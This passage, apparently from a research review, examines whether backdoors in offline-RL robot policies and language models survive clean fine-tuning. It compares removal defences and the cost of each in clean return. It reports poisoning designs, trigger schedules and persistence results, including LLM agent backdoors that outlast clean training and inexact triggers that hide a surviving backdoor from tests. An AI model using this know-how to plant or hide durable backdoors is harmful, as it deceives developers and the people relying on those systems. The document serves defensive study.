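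The table lists those experiments alongside a later one from *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), which fine-tuned coding agents on 5,000 clean records of successful repairs. ASR here is the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's behaviour.

| Source | Model | Clean training after poisoning | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
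| Souly and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | General text, at least 1,700 updates | About 100% | Declined slowly |
| Souly and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 100,000 harmless instructions with answers | Varied with amount of poison | Near 0% |
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 German questions answered in English | Above 80% | Below 30% |
| Souly and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9 billion | 2,000 German questions answered in English | High | Near 0% |
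| *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* | 7 billion | 5,000 software-repair records | 100% | 40% |
| *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* | 3 billion | 5,000 software-repair records | 100% | 49% |

The rows are hard to compare because their units differ. A software-repair record holds a long series of actions, while a Llama record is one question and its answer. Each Pythia update on general text used 1,024 passages, so 1,700 updates covered about 1.7 million passages. The number of steps can be unclear even within one experiment. Souly and colleagues report 32,000 steps of Llama training, but one pass through 100,000 records in batches of 32 takes only about 3,100.

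The German questions seem to have worked with far less data because they targeted the bad behaviour. The trigger made the model switch from English to German, and the clean records taught it to answer even German questions in English. This is not quite the same as trigger coverage, since the records did not need to resemble triggered prompts, but the developer would have to know what the backdoor does. Someone who only suspects that a driving policy has a backdoor would not know whether to collect examples of correct braking or correct steering.

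How quickly Pythia's backdoor faded also depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed into training. Three mixtures each produced an attack success rate close to 100%, but the rate then fell along a different curve for each during clean training, and two of the curves crossed. The backdoors' durability ranking could therefore differ between 1,000 and 3,000 steps.

In a related test, the researchers trained Pythia on five batches of poisoned text near the end of its original training, then continued with clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 500 to 1,000 steps removed about as much of the backdoor as going from 100 to 200. The clean training also quickly stopped the model from reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. A test with an inexact copy of the trigger could therefore have suggested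 that the backdoor was gone while the exact trigger still worked.

Later studies give further examples of survival but do not plot it against dataset size. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), one design of poisoned text left a backdoor that survived three stages of clean training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The test allows 32 attempts per prompt, which makes survival easier to detect than a single attempt would. A model that produced the bad output in 5% of independent attempts would do so at least once in 32 about 81% of the time. Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, found that a backdoor in a model that reasons without writing out its steps survived 25 epochs of clean fine-tuning at standard learning rates.

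The clearest evidence that coverage matters comes from speech models. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) planted backdoors that a particular person's voice activates, then fine-tuned the models on different sets of clean recordings. For Whisper-medium, a speech-recognition model, fine-tuning on any of the sets reduced the backdoor's success rate to 2.3% or less. For a model based on Qwen2.5-3B, unrelated recordings reduced the average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

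Recordings from the same collection as the target speaker's voice worked better on the Qwen model. They removed the backdoor for one speaker whether or not that person's voice was included, but for another only when her own recordings were included.

### What carries over to offline policies

Behavioural cloning is supervised learning, so the classifier and language-model results apply most directly to policies trained that way. The importance of the learning rate is probably the most useful lesson, because Gong and colleagues tried only one rate. The specific learning rates and numbers of images that worked for classifiers are much less likely to carry over.

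*UNIDOOR* (2025) tested ordinary fine-tuning and super-fine-tuning on control policies for two simple simulated tasks, swinging up a two-link arm and balancing a pendulum. Ordinary fine-tuning gradually lowered the attack success rate (ASR) but did not eliminate the backdoor. Super-fine-tuning lowered the ASR less and badly damaged ordinary performance. However, these policies generated their own training data by acting in their environment, so a policy damaged by a high learning rate also produced worse data for the next round of training. A cloned policy might recover from the same disruption, because a fixed dataset of good behaviour would not deteriorate.

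Fine-tuning can fail in more ways when a policy relies on learned values, as in CQL and TD3+BC. These methods train the value network on targets that depend partly on its own estimates for other states. A high learning rate can distort those estimates, and without new experience, nothing corrects the policy when they favour the wrong actions. More training on clean data could therefore make the policy worse at its ordinary task without removing the inflated value of the bad action.

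The sudden drop in ASR between 5,000 and 10,000 images may not appear in continuous control. A classifier's answer flips once the evidence for another class becomes stronger, so a gradual change inside the network can make ASR drop abruptly. A torque, however, can shift gradually from the bad value to the correct one. Return may still change abruptly if the robot either falls or stays up.

Records from an episode are also much less varied than separate photographs. Half-Cheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so 5,000 records could come from five runs of the same repetitive movement. Those records might leave out stumbles, turns and unusual speeds, any of which could be the states that most resemble the trigger. Counting records but not episodes would exaggerate how much clean data the developer has.

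A weak backdoor that remains after fine-tuning can do more harm in an episode than in a single classification, because the trigger can appear many times. Suppose each triggered step still has a 5% chance of making a robot fall. For a classifier, an attack success rate of 5% would look like a successful repair. But if the trigger appears 50 times in a 1,000-step episode and the chances are independent, the robot falls in 92% of episodes. To keep that below 10%, the chance per triggered step has to be about 0.2% or less. An amount of clean data that is enough to repair a classifier could therefore be far too little for a robot.

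### An experiment that would answer the question

Half-Cheetah with behavioural cloning would be a good place to start. It showed the largest recovery in the BAFFLE test, its episodes always have the same length, and cloning avoids the extra complications of learned values. The experiment could vary the quantities as follows:

| Quantity | Values |
|---|---|
| Distinct clean records | 1,000; 10,000; 100,000; 1 million |
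| Gradient steps | Measurements after 5,000; 50,000; 500,000 |
| Learning rate | The original rate, 3 times and 10 times that rate |
| Trigger coverage | 0%; 0.1%; 1% |
| Starting policies | Five poisoned and five clean, each pair from a new seed |

The grid includes BAFFLE's amount of data, training length and learning rate. One long run can supply the measurements at all three lengths, so the grid needs 4 × 3 × 3 × 10 = 360 fine-tuning runs. That is a lot of computing, but Gong and colleagues trained about as many policies just to compare poisoning rates. They ran nine algorithms on four tasks, with one clean dataset and eight poisoned ones for each task, which made 324 policies.

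Coverage is the hardest quantity to control. The researchers know the trigger, so they can record many new episodes in the simulator, measure how close each state is to the trigger, and choose how many near matches to include. If near matches make up 0.1% of ordinary states, as in the earlier rough estimate, building the largest dataset at 1% coverage would take about 10 million simulated steps. When they change the coverage, they should keep the number of episodes similar so that variety doesn't change too. A smaller side experiment could compare 10,000 records from ten whole episodes with 10,000 spread across many episodes.

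The clean policies are the control that the BAFFLE test lacked. Xu and colleagues call such a model a twin. It is trained the same way as the poisoned model, but with the original examples in place of the poisoned ones. For BAFFLE, the twin is a policy trained on the original dataset. Any gain or damage that the same fine-tuning causes in the twin cannot come from removing a backdoor.

Each seed should repeat the poisoning and original training as well as the fine-tuning, because how firmly the backdoor forms can differ between training runs. With five seeds, the 95% confidence interval for an average is about ±1.24 standard deviations. With 11, the number in Xu and colleagues' main grid, it narrows to ±0.67. Researchers could therefore run five seeds for every condition and add more where the results are close.

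Each measurement should include return with and without the trigger, and how far the triggered action is from both the bad action and the correct one. The triggered actions at 0% coverage would show whether forgetting alone can weaken the backdoor. If policies stop improving because they have fitted their clean records, larger datasets should let them improve for longer.

A final test for policies that seem repaired is to train them on poisoned records again. Sha and colleagues did this with a classifier after fine-tuning had reduced its ASR from 95.4% to 7.3%. The backdoor returned within two epochs, whereas a classifier that had never been backdoored needed seven to learn it. By that test, fine-tuning had suppressed the backdoor without fully erasing it. A larger clean set should therefore count as better only if it also makes the backdoor slower to return.

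## How much clean return does removal cost?

Where researchers have measured it, ordinary fine-tuning has reduced a policy's normal performance by only a few percentage points but often left much of the backdoor in place. Stronger updates can remove more of the backdoor but reduce normal performance far more. No study of offline reinforcement learning reports the whole trade-off. Gong and colleagues measured only triggered return after fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues came closest to a full curve, following one Decision Transformer through 10,000 steps of clean fine-tuning.

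### A plot with one hidden axis

A plot of attack success (vertical axis) against normalised clean return (horizontal axis) shows the trade-off most clearly. Each point is one fine-tuning setting, meaning an amount of data, a number of steps and a learning rate. The poisoned policy starts at the top right, with high clean return and a working trigger. Fine-tuning that removes the backdoor without reducing clean return moves the point straight down. Fine-tuning that badly damages the policy moves it left, and often down as well, because a policy that already performs poorly has little return left for the trigger to reduce.

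When the only measurements are returns, a suitable vertical coordinate is the share of the fine-tuned policy's own clean return that the trigger takes away:

remaining trigger loss = 1 − (triggered return after fine-tuning / clean return after fine-tuning)

The recovered share does not measure how much clean return is lost during fine-tuning, because it compares the new triggered return with the old clean return. In the BAFFLE averages for Hopper, scaled so that clean return before fine-tuning is 100, triggered return rose from 60.8 to 62.9. The recovered share is therefore 5%, whatever happened to clean return. If clean return stayed at 100, the trigger still removes 37% of it and the backdoor is almost intact. If clean return fell to 62.9, the trigger no longer does any harm, but the policy has lost 37% of its clean return. The first case is much more likely, because the fine-tuning records,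 although new to the policy, showed the same kind of hopping as the clean records it had trained on. But the published averages do not rule out the second.

A trigger should not help a policy on average, so clean return after fine-tuning should be at least as high as triggered return. The average loss of clean return should therefore be at most about a sixth on Half-Cheetah and the driving task, a little under a third on Walker2D, and 37% on Hopper. The true losses were probably far smaller.

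A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure a policy's clean return but not the strength of its backdoor, and the first is a poor guide to the second. In Huang and colleagues' robot-arm test, most of the backdoor's weakening happened in the first 1,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, when ordinary success barely changed. Most of the loss in ordinary success came later.

The defender has no clear point at which to stop fine-tuning. The usual rule, to stop when performance on held-out clean data no longer improves, would end training almost immediately for a policy that already fits such data. A defender could instead decide in advance how much clean return to give up and train until the policy reaches that limit. This limits the loss of clean return but doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is removed. Measuring clean return also requires running the policy, and a developer who chose offline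 training because trials are dangerous may not be able to run many.

### What poisoning has already cost

Poisoning usually lowers clean return before any repair begins. At a poisoning rate of 10%, policies trained by Gong and colleagues lost an average of 9.6% on Hopper, 0.3% on Half-Cheetah, 3.0% on Walker2D and 0.7% on the driving task. Much of the Hopper loss comes from one algorithm, BEAR, which lost about 35% and raised the average by nearly four percentage points. BEAR's results on Hopper are known to vary a lot. Clean return tended to fall further at poisoning rates of 20%, 30% and 40%.

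Gong and colleagues attribute the trend to having fewer normal records to learn from, but keeping every clean record made little difference in their second experiment. They added poisoned records to the dataset without removing any clean ones, and at 10% the losses were 8.7%, 0.3%, 5.6% and 0.6%. The poisoned records themselves therefore probably cause most of the loss, by taking up part of each training batch and altering parameters that ordinary behaviour also uses. Clean fine-tuning ends that interference, so removing the backdoor this way might raise clean return.

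The measured loss of clean return also depends on the baseline. Suppose a poisoned Hopper policy earns 90.4% of the return of a policy trained on unpoisoned data, and fine-tuning leaves that unchanged. The loss is zero relative to the poisoned policy but 9.6% relative to the policy trained on unpoisoned data. A study that reports only one of these comparisons can make the same repair appear to lose no return or a lot of it.

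Clean performance also depends on how the attacker plants the backdoor. In their reply to reviewers, Gong and colleagues report that planting one through imitation learning, the method used in earlier work on two-player games, lowered clean performance on Walker2D by about 43%.

### How clean return limits the attacker

*CS-GBA* gives the most detailed figures on this loss of clean return. Its attack alters only 5% of the records, concentrating on those where a value network's predictions are most wrong. The table below compares it with a copy of BAFFLE that alters a random 10%. Each cell gives the return under BAFFLE, then under CS-GBA.

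| Task | Algorithm | Clean return | Trigger every 10 steps | Trigger every 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | CQL | 3,402 / 3,430 | 1,336 / 452 | 3,234 / 3,166 |
| Walker2D | IQL | 1,227 / 1,429 | 511 / 141 | 896 / 877 |
| Walker2D | BCQ | 2,052 / 2,035 | 1,081 / 372 | 1,344 / 1,078 |
| Half-Cheetah | CQL | 4,695 / 4,726 | 2,944 / 2,873 | 3,814 / 3,669 |
| Half-Cheetah | IQL | 4,641 / 4,672 | 3,367 / 2,395 | 3,704 / 2,851 |
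| Half-Cheetah | BCQ | 4,591 / 4,607 | 3,569 / 3,288 | 4,071 / 3,832 |
| Hopper | CQL | 951 / 1,941 | 29 / 33 | 286 / 1,377 |
| Hopper | IQL | 1,006 / 1,057 | 37 / 35 | 961 / 942 |
| Hopper | BCQ | 2,157 / 2,174 | 2,043 / 1,139 | 2,110 / 1,605 |

The CS-GBA policies had the lower return in eight of nine cases when the trigger appeared every 10 steps. They also had the higher clean return in eight of nine cases. Many of the gaps are small, and the tables don't include margins of error.

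The damage a trigger does depends heavily on how often it appears. On Walker2D with CQL, the CS-GBA trigger removed 87% of the clean return when it appeared every 10 steps and 8% when it appeared every 20. The BAFFLE fine-tuning test used the 20-step schedule. On the Walker2D policy, that schedule would have left almost no damage for fine-tuning to repair, even though the policy contained the same backdoor.

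On Hopper, a CQL policy poisoned with BAFFLE had a clean return of 951, compared with about 2,000 for an unpoisoned policy. *CS-GBA* calls this "model collapse" and treats the triggered return of 29 as a false positive. The policy was poor enough for a user to notice, but the triggered return is not a false positive, because the trigger still removed 97% of the remaining return. BAFFLE also does not always ruin CQL on Hopper. In the original experiments, which used the medium-expert data instead of the medium data, the poisoned CQL policy had a clean return of 3,075.

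*CS-GBA* then changed one part of its attack at a time, using CQL every time. Each cell in this table gives the clean return, then the return with the trigger shown every 10 steps.

| Version of the attack | Walker2D | Half-Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 5% of records | 3,430 / 452 | 4,726 / 2,873 | 1,941 / 33 |
| 10% of records | 2,382 / 213 | 4,696 / 3,106 | 937 / 34 |
| Random 5% of records | 3,485 / 2,972 | 4,796 / 3,310 | 1,989 / 1,031 |
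| Next 5% by prediction error | 3,087 / 1,580 | 4,712 / 3,345 | 1,820 / 47 |
| Median values as trigger | 3,195 / 2,741 | 4,702 / 3,304 | 978 / 32 |
| BAFFLE-style bad actions | 3,284 / 994 | 4,712 / 2,281 | 997 / 33 |

Doubling the poisoning rate on Walker2D cut triggered return from 452 to 213, but it also cut clean return by 31%. On Hopper, clean return fell by 52% and triggered return stayed near zero. On Half-Cheetah, clean return barely fell. Triggered return there rose on this trigger schedule, but fell from 4,371 to 3,368 with 20 triggered steps in a row.

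The poisoning rate alone does not determine how much clean return falls. On Walker2D with CQL, clean return was 3,402 with the BAFFLE copy, which poisoned a randomly chosen 10% of records, and 2,382 with the CS-GBA attack at the same rate. The attacks also use different triggers and bad actions, so the choice of records may not explain the whole gap.

The median trigger is the most relevant variation for removal. *CS-GBA* attributes the Hopper collapse to ordinary states that resemble the trigger, which the policy confuses with triggered ones. If so, the resemblance that lowers clean return also raises the trigger coverage of clean data, and fine-tuning could both weaken the backdoor and improve ordinary performance. A rare trigger would reduce clean return only slightly and leave the defender few useful records. But resemblance can't be the only cause of collapse, because Hopper's clean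 return also fell below 1,000 when the trigger stayed the same and only the bad actions or the poisoning rate changed.

### How the measures mislead

A policy that performs badly has little return to lose, so an attack on it looks weak. In the BAFFLE results for Hopper, the trigger lowered the return of behavioural cloning from 3,544 to 911, but that of offline SAC only from 496 to 449. Offline SAC's clean return was already close to the 252 of a policy trained to fail, so the small drop does not show that it resisted the backdoor. Fine-tuning that ruined a policy would make it look safe for the same reason.

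Relative losses can instead exaggerate a small drop when the clean return was already low. On Half-Cheetah, offline SAC had hardly learned to run, and its drop of 18 points is a relative loss of 24.3%, larger than the 19.3% for TD3+BC, which dropped 952 points. Policies with a very low clean return are better left out of an average.

The two ways of reading return can contradict each other. When *CS-GBA* doubled the poisoning rate on Hopper, the return with a trigger every 20 steps fell from 1,377 to 920, which suggests a stronger attack. But clean return fell further, so the share lost to the trigger dropped from 29% to 2%, which suggests the backdoor had nearly gone. A trigger every 10 steps still brought the return down to 34, so the backdoor remained.

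Return also gives little information about what the robot did. On Hopper, a return near 1,000 could come from a robot that stands still for the whole episode and collects only the bonus for staying upright, or from one that hops quickly and falls early. More importantly for backdoors, one wrong action in a 1,000-step episode may change the return by less than its normal variation, yet a single wrong action could still matter a great deal if a driving policy took it as the car was entering a junction.

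Action-level ASR detects that case because it compares the triggered action with the attacker's target, but it doesn't measure the resulting harm. Dai and colleagues tested several trigger schedules and found that five triggered steps in a row lowered the model's return from 86.6% to 76.6% of the unattacked level, while ten in a row lowered it to 1.8%. Their strict success threshold also made clean fine-tuning look more effective than it was. After fine-tuning had brought ASR close to zero, the triggered action was still near the attacker's target.

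The ASR for robot arms has a different weakness. Its second factor is the share of ordinary success that the model retains, so a model that fails every task can't score 100%.

That is sensible for judging an attack, which needs a model people will use, but it is misleading for judging a repair. If the backdoor works every time, triggered success is zero and the ASR equals the retained ordinary success. Fine-tuning that destroys 30% of the robot's ordinary skill then lowers the ASR by 30 points without weakening the backdoor.

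General damage can also raise the ASR, as it did for the backdoor in OpenVLA's heavily updated parts. If a model keeps a share r of the clean model's success rate, with or without the trigger, its ASR is r(1 − r), which peaks at 25% when r is one half. Zhou and colleagues report that after fine-tuning on the LIBERO-Goal tasks, their OpenVLA model with a BadVLA backdoor succeeded in 75.5% of trials without the trigger and 67.8% with it, while a clean model succeeded in 95.5% of trials in both conditions. The backdoored model's ASR was 22.9%, but it would have been 16.6% even if the trigger had made no difference.

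The trade-off plot is better with the two factors on separate axes. The vertical axis would show the share of the model's ordinary success that the trigger removes, which for this model is 1 − 67.8/75.5, or 10%. The horizontal axis would show the general loss of skill.

### One score for both axes

Studies of image classifiers often combine the axes in a defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in accuracy) + 1) / 2

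Both falls are expressed as fractions, so a fall from 90% to 40% is 0.5. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, a perfect one approaches 1, and one that destroys accuracy without weakening the attack approaches 0.

Dai and colleagues instead use the harmonic mean of ASR and retained clean return. This suits attackers, who need both to be high, but it is ambiguous for defenders because the score drops to zero whether the backdoor disappears or the policy stops working.

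The DER can be adapted to normalised return by putting the recovered share in place of the fall in ASR:

return rating = (max(0, recovered share) − max(0, clean loss) + 1) / 2

Clean loss is the fall in normalised clean return divided by the normalised clean return before fine-tuning, and the recovered share is capped at 1. The recovered share is a better measure of removal here than the remaining trigger loss. A policy that performs badly even without the trigger may have no trigger loss left, which would count as full removal, but its triggered return will not have recovered.

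For Half-Cheetah in the BAFFLE test, the rating would be between 0.55 and 0.65, depending on how much fine-tuning reduced clean return. By this measure, fine-tuning was therefore better than doing nothing. For Hopper, the range is 0.34 to 0.53, so we can't tell from the published averages whether fine-tuning helped or hurt.

A single score still doesn't show how much usefulness a defence gives up for safety. Dai and colleagues tested a defence that filters the state before the model receives it. In one setting, it cut ASR from 100% to 0% but reduced clean return from 83.8% of the unattacked level to 1.1%. If clean return replaces accuracy in the DER, the defence scores 0.59, higher than no defence, even though the robot can no longer do its job. A developer should first rule out every setting with an unacceptable loss of clean return, and then compare the DERs of the rest.

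### What happened to ordinary performance

The table lists results from studies that measured both backdoor removal and clean performance. Clean return is given as a percentage of the unattacked model's return, and ordinary success as a percentage of trials. The DER uses whichever of these two the study measured. Most rows describe defences other than fine-tuning, because few fine-tuning tests report both removal and clean performance.

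| Policy | Treatment | Ordinary performance | Attack success | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, Half-Cheetah | 10,000 steps of clean fine-tuning | About 98% → 91.7% | About 100% → 4.0% | 0.95 |
| Decision Transformer, three robots | Removing 20% of neurons, chosen by activation | 72.3% → 37.9% | 100% → 33.3% | 0.66 |
| Decision Transformer, three robots | Removing 20% of neurons, chosen by weight size | 80.2% → 29.0% | 100% → 100% | 0.24 |
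| OpenVLA-OFT, hijacking backdoor | 1,000 steps of clean fine-tuning | 95.2% → 94.6% | 86.4% → 77.4% | 0.54 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, hijacking backdoor | 5,000 steps of clean fine-tuning | 95.2% → 90.2% | 86.4% → 73.4% | 0.54 |
| OpenVLA, INFUSE backdoor | Resetting 20% of modules | 95.0% → 93.2% | 95.3% → 90.4% | 0.52 |

Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the Decision Transformer on only ten clean trajectories (10,000 records on Half-Cheetah), for a tenth of the original number of training steps. The starting values in that row are averages over several versions of the attack, so the loss of about six points of clean return is approximate. It is still by far the best trade-off in the table, but it comes from one model, one random seed and one target action. The ASR also overstates the repair, because the triggered action stayed close to the target. Dai and colleagues did not report triggered return after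 fine-tuning, which would show whether the robot ran any better.

Before any pruning, the backdoored models' average clean return ranged from 62.8% to 88.2% across their pruning tests. Variation that large could easily hide a six-point drop on a single robot.

Huang and colleagues' hijacking backdoor has the same DER after 1,000 and 5,000 steps, because the longer training weakened the attack slightly more but also reduced ordinary skill enough to cancel the gain. Zhou and colleagues reset up to a fifth of the model's modules in search of the INFUSE backdoor. ASR fell slightly, but partly because its formula includes ordinary success, which also fell.

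In other tests of policies, the loss of clean return is less clear. Wang, Javed and colleagues suspected that their fine-tuning had overfitted the 1,000 normal episodes and made the players worse in general. That could explain why one policy won fewer triggered games afterwards, but they did not report its winning rate without the trigger. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, where the agent kept playing, ordinary return hardly changed, but after 64,000 further steps, opponents who used the trigger could still cut the agent's return by 81.4%.

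Accuracy losses vary much more among the classifier studies with stronger updates. Wei and colleagues' extended fine-tuning reduced accuracy only a little, and Sha and colleagues' high learning rates reduced it somewhat more. At the other extreme, the method that estimates the trigger's effect inside the network lowered a traffic-sign classifier's accuracy by 24 percentage points when clean data were scarce. If ASR fell from 100% to 0, that result would still have a DER of 0.88, although the classifier would probably be too inaccurate to use in a car.

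The same amount of disturbance from fine-tuning may reduce a robot's performance more than a classifier's, because a robot's mistakes affect everything that follows. If stronger fine-tuning gave Hopper an extra 0.1% chance of falling at each step, a policy that used to complete all 1,000 steps would last 632 on average and lose about 37% of its return. The same increase in a classifier's error rate would lower its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

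## What must change for fine-tuning to remove a backdoor?

For fine-tuning to remove a backdoor reliably, either the training data must make the triggered action count as an error or the developer must discard the weights that produce it. A developer with only clean data has fairly crude options, such as making larger updates or resetting part of the network. A developer who knows the trigger can correct the response to it directly, and researchers have nearly eliminated three backdoors in robot policies this way. A developer who knows which records are poisoned can try to make the policy forget them, but the best-developed method for doing this in offline policies has a weakness that matters for backdoors.

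### Stronger fine-tuning with clean data alone

Raising the learning rate is the easiest change to make, and in image classifiers the rate often determined whether a backdoor survived. But a higher rate has no effect on a weight whose gradient is zero. In the two-weight policy, f = wx + bz, the backdoor is in the weight b, and without trigger coverage even a hundredfold increase in the learning rate leaves b unchanged.

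Larger updates to a deep network can also weaken a backdoor by changing parameters it shares with ordinary behaviour, but they degrade that behaviour too, as super-fine-tuning did in the UNIDOOR tests.

Stronger weight decay would be more selective, because training on clean data restores only the weights that the data use. Suppose the step size is 0.003 (10 times the value in the earlier example) and the decay strength is 0.01 (100 times). In the two-weight policy, b halves in about 23,000 steps with no trigger coverage, while w settles about 1% below its correct value if x has a variance of 1. But in a real network, decay would also erode useful skills that rarely appear in the clean data, such as recovering from a stumble.

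Training every layer matters when the backdoor is in weights that fine-tuning normally freezes or barely changes, as with the INFUSE backdoor in OpenVLA. *VLA-Forget* (2026), which proposes a way to remove chosen behaviours from robot policies, gives another reason to train several parts together. The unwanted behaviour can come from the vision encoder, the projector or the language model, so editing the vision encoder alone may suppress the response to a visual trigger but leave the tendency to take the harmful action. But unfreezing the backdoor's weights doesn't help if clean observations don't activate the backdoor, because those weights then get no gradient.

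Resetting a layer avoids this problem. The developer replaces the layer's weights with random values, then trains on clean data until ordinary performance returns. In the two-weight policy, resetting b from 1 to a random value around 0.1 would immediately remove about 90% of the backdoor, and training on clean data would not push b back up. A reset also makes the policy's errors large again, so training changes the remaining layers more than ordinary fine-tuning would.

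Choosing which layers to reset is difficult. When Zhou and colleagues reset a fifth of OpenVLA's modules, the INFUSE backdoor barely weakened. Resetting only the action head would not help against a backdoor in earlier layers, because those layers could still send the new head features so unusual that the robot fails. The more layers a developer resets, the more clean data the policy needs to relearn its task, and resetting all of them means retraining from scratch.

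### Correcting the response to a known trigger

A developer who knows the trigger can fine-tune the policy on triggered observations paired with correct actions. Gradient descent will change whichever weights are responsible for the backdoor, so the developer doesn't have to find them. *TMT*, which is mainly about detecting backdoors while a robot is running, also tests a version of this method that needs no separate clean policy.

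The method relies on a backdoored policy usually acting well when the trigger is absent. A frozen copy of the policy serves as the teacher, and the student starts from the same weights and continues training. The teacher chooses each action from the trigger-free observation, and the researchers carry out that action in two versions of the scene, one with the trigger and one without. Because both versions go through the same actions, they stay matched, and the teacher's action remains suitable for both.

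Let s be a normal observation and s* the same situation with the trigger. The student minimises the average over all pairs of

(student(s) − teacher(s))² + (student(s*) − teacher(s))²

The left-hand term keeps ordinary behaviour as it was. The student and teacher start out identical, so this term is zero at first and the first update comes entirely from the right-hand term. That term measures how far the trigger moves the action away from normal.

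Including triggered states in the training data supplies the error that clean data lack. In the one-step formula, the relevant kernel value is now K(s*, s*), the squared length of the gradient at the triggered state, which is zero only if no parameter affects the output there. In the two-weight policy, half the records now contain the trigger. With the original step size of 0.0003, b halves in about 4,600 steps, compared with 231,000 when 1% of records contain the trigger.

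*TMT* tested the method on OpenVLA-OFT policies with three backdoors, using the long tasks in LIBERO-10. BadVLA makes the robot fail when it sees a white patch, GoBA makes it go for a particular box instead of the objects in its instruction, and DropVLA makes it open its gripper. The table shows how often the robot completed its instructed task.

| Backdoor | Without trigger, before → after | With trigger, before → after |
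|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% → 91.8% | 0.0% → 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% → 94.6% | 0.4% → 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% → 94.4% | 0.0% → 95.5% |

The recovered share, calculated from success rates, is at least 98% for all three. Ordinary success fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. By comparison, clean fine-tuning on new tasks recovered roughly 64% for BadVLA in the INFUSE study, although the tasks and triggers differed.

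*TMT* reports no separate ASR for purification, but its success rates allow an estimate. The robot-arm formula gives an ASR of nearly 100% before purification and less than 2% afterwards, assuming that a clean model would succeed as often, with or without the trigger, as the backdoored policy originally did without it. For GoBA, the robot completed its instructed task in 94.8% of triggered trials, so it can have gone for the box instead in at most 5.2%.

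These results are preliminary, and *TMT* does not give the number of paired rollouts. Matching the two scenes is much easier in a simulator than on a real robot, where the arm or an object may end up in a slightly different place each time. If the trigger is a patch in the camera image, a developer could paste it into recorded images instead of setting up the second scene. For Hopper, they could overwrite the three velocity readings in the clean records and keep the original actions.

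With CQL, IQL or TD3+BC, copying the teacher's actions corrects the policy but leaves the value network's inflated estimate for the bad action. If the developer then resumes ordinary offline training on data that include triggered states, that estimate could shift the policy back towards that action. To prevent this, the developer would have to correct the value network as well, or make copying the last step.

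### When the reconstructed trigger is wrong

A defender usually doesn't have the trigger and must reconstruct it, often by searching for a small change to the observation that makes the policy behave abnormally. In the BAFFLE experiments, a standard reconstruction method called Neural Cleanse identified only two of 36 poisoned policies. BAFFLE attributes this to the lack of a fixed target action. The backdoor lowers the return without forcing one particular output, so a search can't find it by looking for changes that all lead to the same output.

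Training on an inexact reconstruction of the trigger may remove only part of the backdoor response. Suppose a linear policy responds when the observation moves in one direction, the true trigger, and the defender trains on a reconstructed direction whose cosine similarity to it is c. Training removes only the part of the response that lies along the reconstructed direction, so a fraction 1 − c² of the backdoor remains, which is 19% at a similarity of 0.9 and 75% at 0.5. In both cases, the policy would appear fully repaired when tested with the reconstructed trigger.

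*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences on agents that learned by trial and error. On the Atari game Breakout, a backdoored agent scored 445 without the trigger and 33 with it. Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE, which both reconstruct the trigger, left the triggered score at 23 and 31. Neural Cleanse also cut the score without the trigger to 253, while FeatureRE did not lower it. SHINE, which reconstructs the trigger and then fine-tunes the agent, raised the triggered score to 571. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to how accurately each method reconstructed the trigger.

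SHINE also became less effective when the trigger was harder to find. It looks for unusual rewards, and it recovered all of the lost performance against standard attacks but only 72% when the attacker limited the changes to the reward. These agents learned by acting in their environments, so the figures are better evidence about the importance of identifying the trigger accurately than about offline fine-tuning.

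### Forgetting the poisoned records

A developer who knows which records are poisoned can try to undo their effect without retraining the whole policy, which is known as machine unlearning. *TrajDeleter* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for offline reinforcement learning that removes the influence of whole trajectories in two phases.

The forgetting phase takes 8,000 training steps. It adjusts the policy to maximise

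average Q(s, π(s)) over the kept data − λ × average Q(s, π(s)) over the data to forget

where λ is 1 in the main experiments. At each step, the method samples trajectories from both sets and compares the value of each recorded action with the average value of the policy's actions in that state. In kept states, it makes actions with above-average values more likely, and in states to be forgotten, it makes them less likely. It then updates Q from the recorded rewards in both sets.

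The convergence phase takes another 2,000 steps and uses only the kept data. It pulls the new value estimates back towards those of the original policy while continuing to improve the new policy's actions. Forgetting can otherwise make the policy unstable. Without this phase, the average return was about 1,300 lower on Hopper but slightly higher on Half-Cheetah.

Gong, Li and colleagues measured forgetting with an audit that compares a policy's value estimates along a trajectory with those of policies known to have trained on it. On Hopper, the audit still detected 73.8% of the target trajectories after ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining data, compared with 7.4% after TrajDeleter and 2.7% after retraining from scratch. Like the BAFFLE result, the high figure for fine-tuning suggests that further training on good data leaves much of the old data's influence in place. But the audit may overstate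 how much TrajDeleter forgets, because the method's forgetting phase deliberately lowers the value estimates that the audit examines. For five of the six algorithms tested on Hopper, the audit detected none of the target trajectories after TrajDeleter, although it sometimes detected some in policies that had never trained on them.

The TrajDeleter paper also tests the method against poisoning, but not against backdoors. Altering the actions in 1% or 5% of the trajectories, without adding a trigger, reduced the average return on Hopper by 37%. TrajDeleter restored the return to the level of policies trained on unpoisoned data, and did the same on Half-Cheetah and Walker2D.

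That success might not carry over to a backdoor. The altered trajectories contained ordinary states, so the policy could still learn from the kept data what to do in them. With a backdoor, the states to forget are the triggered ones, and the kept data may contain nothing similar. Lowering the value of the policy's actions in those states would at first push it away from the bad action, whose value the poisoning has inflated. But nothing would push it towards the correct action, so the robot might fall over in a different way. Q would also keep training on the false rewards throughout the forgetting phase.

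A developer who has identified the poisoned records may be able to do better by examining them. In BAFFLE's Hopper data, three velocity readings have the same values in every poisoned record, so comparing the records would reveal the trigger. The developer could then use paired training, which supplies correct actions.

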